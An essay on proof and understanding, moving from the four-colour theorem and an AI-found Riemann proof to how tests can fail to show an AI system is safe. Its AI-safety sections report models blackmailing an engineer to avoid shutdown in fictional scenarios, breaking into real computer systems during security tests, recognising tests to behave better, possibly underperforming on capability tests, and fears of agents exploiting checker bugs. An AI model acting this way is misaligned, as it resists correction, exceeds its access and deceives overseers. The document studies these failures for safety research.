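The algebra is beyond doubt, but many students who can reproduce it couldn't say where the square comes from. A picture is more helpful. Three dots placed in an L shape around one dot make a 2 × 2 square, and five more around that make a 3 × 3 square, so each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next. Someone who sees this can also work out what happens in three dimensions, where the successive shells of a cube contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, which add up to 64, or 4³. By Woodward's test, which is whether someone can say what would happen if things were different, that person understands the result better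 than someone who has only the algebra.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 a student named Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of the English counties with four colours without giving neighbours the same one, and wondered whether four would be enough for any map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in it.

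Kempe's plan was sound, and later mathematicians kept it. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. We can assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner. If country i has d_i neighbours, a formula of Euler's implies that

$$\sum_i (6 - d_i) = 12,$$

counting the area outside the map as a country. The sum is positive, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. If it has four or fewer, we can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back, swapping some colours if necessary to free one for it. The map then didn't need five colours after all. Kempe's mistake was in the case of five neighbours.

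Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken got round this in 1976 by using a list of nearly 2,000 larger clusters of countries in place of the single country with five neighbours. They argued, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these clusters. A computer then worked for about 1,200 hours to show that such a map couldn't contain any of them. For a cluster with a ring of 14 countries around it, the computer had to consider 199,291 ways of colouring the ring.

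The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem had changed the meaning of "proof". He thought a traditional proof is convincing, can be formalized, and can be surveyed, meaning that people can read it through and check it. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's calculations. People trusted the computer's report that it had ruled out every case, much as physicists trust an instrument's reading. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. He compared the computer to Simon, a genius in an imaginary community of mathematicians. Simon's colleagues check his results and always find them right, so they start accepting new ones because "Simon says". This is reliabilism, which justifies a belief by the reliability of its source, and Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had never before counted it as proof.

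Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument can be a proof without being surveyable. On this view, the computer changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long proofs by hand also depend on experience, so if that makes a proof experimental, mathematics had already been experimental for centuries. For example, a mathematician who adds up a long column of figures trusts that she has copied them correctly, and usually trusts her colleagues as well.

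Later history mostly supports these replies. In the early 1980s, a student checked about 40% of the part Appel and Haken had done by hand and found an error, which they had to repair. In the 1990s, another team reduced the list to 633 clusters and used a computer to check both halves of the argument. In 2005, Georges Gonthier, with help from Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in a program called Coq. Sceptics then had to trust only the small part of Coq that checks logical steps, rather than software written specially for colouring maps.

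Gonthier's proof did little to explain why four colours are enough, since the reason was still that all 633 clusters turn out to be harmless. William Thurston, a leading geometer of the twentieth century, had already written in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy came from a wish to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubt about it. In a passage that Terence Tao quotes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Thurston said that mathematicians are not trying to meet a production quota of theorems. He measured their success by whether their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

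In the 1970s, William Thurston proved one result after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians left the subject, partly because they thought he was about to finish it. His papers recorded the theorems but not the way of thinking that led him to them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and that field grew. His experience suggests that solving problems too fast for others to follow can harm a field, even if every proof is correct and its author understands it.

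### What a checker guarantees

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but that it has so many steps that a computer is needed in practice. In 1998 Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all of it. He and his colleagues then produced a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and ran to roughly 500,000 lines. AI has made such work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

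That proof is in Lean, the program most mathematicians use for this purpose. Lean's small core, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who found it or whether they were lucky or honest. Lean's users also maintain Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that they can use in new proofs.

But the kernel checks only that the steps prove the statement that someone typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and suppose someone formalizes it as

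$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \geq 3.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean will accept it as a statement but reject any proof of it, so the author should eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required a to be a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, the statement would be true because no such number exists, and the kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

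A person who knows Lean can spot these errors in a short statement, but it is much harder when the statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard's post mentions that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the part that defines the 26 exceptional groups. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. People don't need to understand the argument of a checked proof, but somebody still has to understand the statement it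 proves.

The kernel could also have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unasked, but he built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Mathematicians now run important proofs through several checkers written by different people. Tymoczko was right that trust in machines had entered mathematics, but the machines are now small programs that people can study, and they check every step of a proof, whereas tests of a medical model only sample the patients it may be used on.

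### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

The product on the right runs over all primes p. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. The zeros at the negative even numbers are easy to explain. Riemann guessed that all the others have real part ½, and so lie on a single vertical line.

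The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard smooth estimate of that number. If Riemann was right, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The formula allows an error of about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263.

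Computers have confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than 12 trillion zeros. That would be an excellent record for a medical treatment, but mathematicians have good reason not to accept it as proof, because a pattern can hold in every case tested and still fail. For example, the estimate li(x) is larger than the actual number of primes up to x for every x that anyone has tested. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often, and the first reversal is probably near 10³¹⁶.

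On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him towards the end. He published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates is more than people had ever written in Lean by themselves. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, volunteers who unpacked the code counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Alpöge and Claude had also produced a prose version, whose first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided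 not to publish it.

At two minutes a page, a mathematician would need about four working years to read those pages. On the evening of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a checker called nanoda had accepted the formal proof in under 28 minutes, and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. The risk of having proved the wrong statement was also unusually small, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem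 was exactly the same.

Mathematicians could use the result immediately. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had already proved hundreds of theorems beginning "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Alpöge also proved a generalized version, which covers related functions that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a test for whether an odd number n is prime. In a later form of the test, a program does a quick calculation with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which takes fewer than a million calculations for a number of 300 digits. If n passes them all, it is certainly prime, provided that the generalized hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof removes that condition, and people can rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

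*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maier adds that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. According to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026), mathematicians had knowledge at the moment of certification, because they could publicly give their grounds for accepting the theorem. Explaining why the argument works is a separate achievement, which the paper calls understanding and describes as a grasp of how ideas are connected that is clear enough for people to ask meaningful questions about them.

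### Unpacking the proofs

The general strategy of Alpöge's proof was clear from his note. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which the task is to count the solutions of certain equations. A polynomial of degree d, unless it is zero everywhere, has at most d roots, and a root at which it vanishes m times over counts as m roots. If there are N solutions and the polynomial vanishes m times at each of them, then

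$$mN \leq d, \quad \text{so} \quad N \leq \frac{d}{m}.$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes 50 times at every solution would prove that there are at most 20 solutions. Stepanov was skilled at building low-degree polynomials that vanish many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times, because the idea depends on differentiation and a whole number can't be differentiated. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating vanishing many times with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

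Others soon made the argument more accessible. McBurnett describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition and later produced a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, also working with Claude, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it still takes on trust. By 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, in a lecture theatre that was packed, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

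This is fast progress for a proof less than two weeks old, but a shorter proof isn't necessarily an explanation, as the 633 clusters show. Mathematicians have usually taken the ability to extend a method as evidence of understanding. Within ten days, Axiom extended Alpöge's method to a further family of functions, assuming three published theorems. But when an AI company extends a method, it is no longer safe to infer that a person has understood it.

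In the 1930s Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied functions that share much of the zeta function's symmetry but have zeros off the line where the Riemann hypothesis places the zeta function's nontrivial zeros. Unlike the zeta function, these functions cannot be written as a product over primes. Somebody who understands why the hypothesis is true should be able to point to the step in a proof that would fail for these functions.

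Number theorists had much less difficulty with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's models proved in October 2026. This weaker hypothesis is that, for some fixed number θ below 1, no zero has a real part greater than θ. The error in estimating the number of primes up to x is then at most about x^θ. If x is 10¹⁰⁰ and θ is 0.9, the error could be around 10⁹⁰, whereas the full hypothesis limits it to around 10⁵⁰. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

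OpenAI announced the result on 6 October. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had already worked through the proof. It used techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered, which must have made it easier to follow. Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but Dunn found "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This finding changed what number theorists believed about their own tools, and they could not have learned it from a checker's verdict. AI found both proofs, so coming from AI does not by itself make a proof unintelligible. The length of the argument and its distance from what experts already know seem to matter more.

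A proof that people can read may also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil publicized a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 940 pages long, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents then formalized it in Lean. They found 293 statements false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

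### Whether a proof has to be understood

Some philosophers deny that unreadable code is a proof in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. A proof is special, they say, because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since each of them can in principle check it alone. To check it, people need an argument whose ideas they can grasp and pass on. Duede had earlier argued that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests a conjecture, since mathematicians can prove it without the network. That argument doesn't cover Alpöge's case, where the proof itself is opaque.

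De Toffoli and Duede accept, as they must, that mathematicians often rely on one another in practice. Before Axiom's formal proof, the classification of finite simple groups was spread over thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and perhaps nobody had checked them all. Their argument therefore depends on what people could do in principle. But in principle a very patient person could also check 17 million lines of Lean, because each step is elementary. She would then not have to take anyone's word for the theorem, but she might still have no idea why it was true. Understanding is therefore a separate good from not having to take other people's word, and it was what Alpöge's proof most clearly lacked in November.

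Understanding a proof also has practical uses that a checker cannot replace. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a good proof as a kind of causal narrative that shows readers which parts of the argument are crucial and which are routine. Those readers can judge where else the method might work and whether a mistake is fatal, since a single misplaced sign may ruin a calculation but leave the strategy sound. OpenAI has had to retract three of its October papers because of one sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

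In his own essay, Tao treats a correct proof as an early stage in a longer process. He starts with the simplest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without achieving what mathematicians want. People would send in wrong solutions, so somebody has to verify them. A verified solution might be incomprehensible, so it also needs a clear explanation. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and use it in their own work, and finally it should become part of the standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

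Tao warned in August that AI might soon produce a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain, and Alpöge's proof arrived three months later. It took a day to verify, but digesting it could take years. Tao expects such delays to become normal because AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, and he calls the result "proof indigestion". He also doubts that better AI writing would completely solve the problem. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, for example in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know to slow down. A very smooth exposition can make every step look equally easy.

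Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took a stronger position in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but said that companies were harming mathematics by racing to solve famous ones as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Goodhart's law gives this argument some support. The number of solved problems was a fair measure of a field's understanding when people could hardly solve a problem without learning something, but it is a much worse measure now. Thurston's experience with foliations also makes their fear of harm plausible. In the weeks since the Riemann proof, though, many mathematicians have rushed into the subject rather than leaving it.

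People who work on formal proofs tend to value certainty more highly. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science and civilization. On that view, a checked proof is already a success, because anyone can safely build on it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warns that doing it badly and as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

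Many others think that understanding can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to the work of explaining the new ideas. Alpöge expects much simpler versions of his proof and plans to write it up properly. McBurnett notes that AI is already helping with this work, and cites the mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch, who want mathematicians to earn more recognition for explaining results and less for being first to prove them.

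The quasi-Riemann proof supports this optimism, since experts needed only two weeks to see how it worked, but the four-colour theorem does not. Twenty years after Appel and Haken proved the theorem, the best proof still had hundreds of cases, and for decades after that nobody found one that a person could check by hand. There may be no short reason why four colours are enough.

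## AI safety: whether test results can show a system is safe

Developers have no formal proof that an AI system will behave well in every situation, so they test it on a small sample of the situations it will meet. This is usually tolerable because they can correct the remaining faults as users find them. Many AI safety researchers think testing isn't enough to rule out the failures they fear most, such as an AI agent that deceives its supervisors or attacks a power grid. Such a failure could do enormous damage the first time it happens, and tests could miss it because it is too rare or arises only in conditions that nobody can safely create in advance. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, and people also need to know why the system behaves as it does.

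Nguyen argues that alignment puts understanding before performance, reversing the field's usual priority. A benchmark can show what a system can do, but alignment also requires ruling out some behaviour, and researchers need clear moral concepts to decide which. They also need to know whether a system has adopted the aims they intended, because otherwise they can't predict what it will do outside its training conditions. Nguyen is writing about highly capable agents, so his claim doesn't imply that people need a theory before they trust a chatbot with simple tasks such as suggesting a recipe.

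### Rare failures

Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests 100,000 similar conversations has a chance of

$$e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$$

of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then holds 100 million conversations a day, it will do the harmful thing about 100 times a day. By the same arithmetic that applies to aircraft, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

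Developers can run tests on that scale more easily than aircraft makers can. The essay *the perilous state of frontier ai* cites a method that OpenAI published in June 2026 for predicting a model's behaviour by simulating its release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the method predicted that a fault would appear in 20 of every 100,000 messages, the true number would typically be between 13 and 30. That accuracy is impressive for ordinary faults, but the method could not predict rates below about one in 200,000 messages, and a much rarer fault could still occur many times a day in a popular product.

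Failures can be hard to find even after they have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them real access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company found the fourth case only later, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

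All four cases in the 481 million came from tests built by one partner, so the very low overall rate is weak evidence of how often models would do this in similar conditions. These models had also been told that nothing they attacked was real, which may have made the harm more likely. This complicates the worry that models behave well because they recognise a test.

### Models that recognise a test

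In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The software checked signs such as the steering wheel's position, which hardly changes in a laboratory, and ran the pollution controls fully only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have produced the same good results. Researchers had found the high emissions by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars on the road.

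A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers deliberately programmed to do so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

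Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) that was associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The true rate could be higher than that figure, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition. It could also be lower, because changing a network's activations can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to distinguish these from the behaviour that recognition had been masking. But the original 0% is no longer a credible measurement of how the model would behave in real use.

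Probability theory shows how much recognition can weaken a test. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a safe model always passes the test. If an unsafe model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 1.1%. Now suppose an unsafe model has a 95% chance of recognising the test and always behaves well when it does, but still passes only 10% of the time when it doesn't. It will then pass 95.5% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 9.6%. Repeating the test will hardly help if the model recognises it by the same signs each time.

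The calculation assumes the worst case, that an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. But a model might recognise a test and behave no differently. Developers therefore need to know whether recognition changes behaviour, and they can't always learn this from what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model's activations indicated that it interpreted a situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this.

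Their technique uses two other language models. One turns the activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Researchers train the two together, so a description that omits important information produces a worse reconstruction. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. The technique shares the weakness of other post-hoc explanations and seems most useful for suggesting what to investigate.

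More realistic tests are another remedy, and road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Nanda and colleagues doubt that such tests will be enough in the long run, because it is very difficult to construct test data that a capable model cannot distinguish from real use.

### Better scores without better behaviour

A score can also mislead when developers have trained the model on cases like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models did this in fictional scenarios, each of which offered an unethical way to achieve the model's goal. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on older Claude models, whose original training data dated from before the scenarios were published.

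They first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

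The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These were much less like the test, because the model was not in the dilemma itself and had no action to take. Yet about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice reduced misaligned behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

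Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Both the training on test-like scenarios and the misbehavior in unfamiliar situations were reasons to distrust Sonnet 4.5's good results.

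This is strong evidence that a safety score can improve while the trait it is meant to measure does not. It is weaker evidence that researchers need to understand how networks work, because the "why" in the paper's title refers to reasons in the training text, and the model's parameters remained as hard to read as before. Kutasov and colleagues found their methods through controlled experiments and say they can't fully explain several of the results, which limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings. That caution seems justified, since Lindsey (2026) wrote seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly.

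Defenders of measurable progress can cite a more encouraging experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used scores on several safety benchmarks to improve it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

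The two studies may disagree because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that researchers already know how to measure. They acknowledge that automated research could be dangerous on harder problems, where people might not notice an agent's mistakes. Their experiment therefore supports using scores to correct known faults, but developers can't use this method on a fault they don't know how to measure.

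### METR's review of a safety case

Companies usually base their safety claims on more than test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. To support the last claim, the company cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how these models were trained, and its alignment tests. The report also relies on monitoring and other safeguards in case the tests have missed something. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

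Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

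Limited capability is a good and easily understood reason to expect a system to be safe. Watt didn't need to know exactly how a boiler fails for his low-pressure boilers to be safer than later ones. But this protection disappears as capabilities grow, and companies are trying to increase them. Developers also have to measure capabilities with tests, so a model that deliberately did badly could appear safer than it was.

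Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. The good behaviour of today's models is evidence that present methods work on them. Whether it is also evidence about much more capable models depends on why the methods work.

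### What proofs of security added to cryptography

Cryptographers have long dealt with systems that seemed safe because every known attack had failed. The sixteenth-century Vigenère cipher shifts each letter of a message by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. People called it indecipherable for some three hundred years, although a few codebreakers solved individual messages. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general method. If a word appears twice in the message and lines up with the same part of the keyword both times, the cipher turns it into the same letters, and the distance between them is a multiple of the keyword's length. Repetitions 30 and 42 letters apart suggest that the length divides 6. If it is 6, every sixth letter has the same shift, and the codebreaker can find each shift by counting how often each letter appears among those that share it.

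Modern experts have made similar mistakes. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, reached the fourth round of an American government competition in July 2022. It was based on an idea from 2011 that experts had studied for more than a decade without breaking. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core.

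Cryptographers learned to state exactly what they wanted a cipher to do. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy to mean that seeing the encrypted message C tells an eavesdropper nothing about the original M:

$$P(M = m \mid C = c) = P(M = m).$$

Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can have perfect secrecy, meaning that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message, if its key is random, never reused and at least as long as the message. Such keys are usually impractical, so in 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a weaker definition of security. In one common version, an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, picked by a coin toss. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing time has a chance noticeably better than ½ of guessing which message was encrypted.

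This definition covers every attacker within the limit on computing time, including those using methods nobody has thought of. Cryptographers prove that a cipher meets it by showing that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem they believe to be hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People believe they are largely because many mathematicians have tried to solve them quickly and failed, so the case for the cipher's security still depends on a record of failed attacks. The proof does, however, let mathematicians concentrate their attacks on one clearly stated problem instead of on every detail of every cipher.

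The assumption behind such a proof can still be false, as the attack on SIKE showed. A definition of security can also omit a real danger. The usual definitions didn't cover how long a computer takes to use a secret key, and in 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could discover keys by measuring that time. Cryptographers also don't insist on a proof in every case. The American government adopted the cipher AES without one in 2001, after years of public attempts to break the candidates.

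AI safety has no definitions as exact as these. Researchers can prove some limited things, such as that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer. Nguyen notes that such methods are difficult to apply to modern architectures and generally work only where people can state precisely what correct behaviour is. Nobody can yet state this precisely for honesty or for respecting human oversight. The history of cryptography still supports part of the safety argument, because experts who have failed to break a system may not have found the right attack. It also suggests that clearer definitions of failure would be useful well before anyone can prove that a system never fails.

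### Interpretability as a safety tool

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people had almost never understood so little about a technology they had built. He thought this made it hard to find convincing evidence of deception in a model or to rule it out. By 2027, he wanted something like a medical scan for AI that could reliably detect most of a model's problems, but he worried that extremely capable systems would arrive first.

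By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks because progress had been disappointing. One difficulty is that when researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part did.

Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people can name, were also disappointing. The team had expected detectors built from these features to work better in unfamiliar conditions, but they mostly did not. The reconstructed activations also differed noticeably from the real ones. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, including a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But a pattern derived from a single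 pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well for suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

The team now judges interpretability by whether it helps with specific tasks, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. These tasks resemble the benchmarks that critics of unexplained success distrust. The researchers are aware that a good score can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every careful deception. However, predicting the effect of a change is close to Woodward's test of understanding, so a good score on that task would be stronger evidence of understanding than a benchmark score usually is.

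Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Its long-term aim had been to break networks down into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because the need for such work has grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Investigators of incidents like the unauthorised break-ins also want to know what led a model to act as it did.

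The opposing case is strongest here, because methods that researchers developed by trial have made models behave better, while full understanding remains distant and may, as Nguyen suspects, be impossible. But Sonnet 4.5 also shows that partial understanding can help. Although the researchers were far from understanding the whole model, they knew enough about one pattern in its activations to discover that a perfect score was wrong.

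### Two uses of the streetlight

Some writers on alignment use LeCun's image of lost keys under a street light to criticise almost the opposite habit from the one he criticised. They think researchers concentrate on faults they can measure in current models because this produces steady results, and give too little attention to problems that could lead to catastrophe, such as detecting deception by a system more capable than its supervisors. A reader commenting on *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* had already used the image against practitioners, suggesting that people who optimise metrics half-blindly could reach a dead end.

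Both versions object to choosing a problem because it is easy. LeCun's concern was that theorists chose problems they could prove things about, while the alignment writers' concern is that experimenters choose problems they can score. Chen and colleagues openly choose problems they can score. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting where current models offer useful feedback. If even the best available tasks tell researchers very little, they recommend usually waiting until more capable models make the problem easier to study. Waiting is sensible if dangerous behaviour first appears in a mild form, but it is a much worse plan if the first model that shows the behaviour clearly can already do serious harm.
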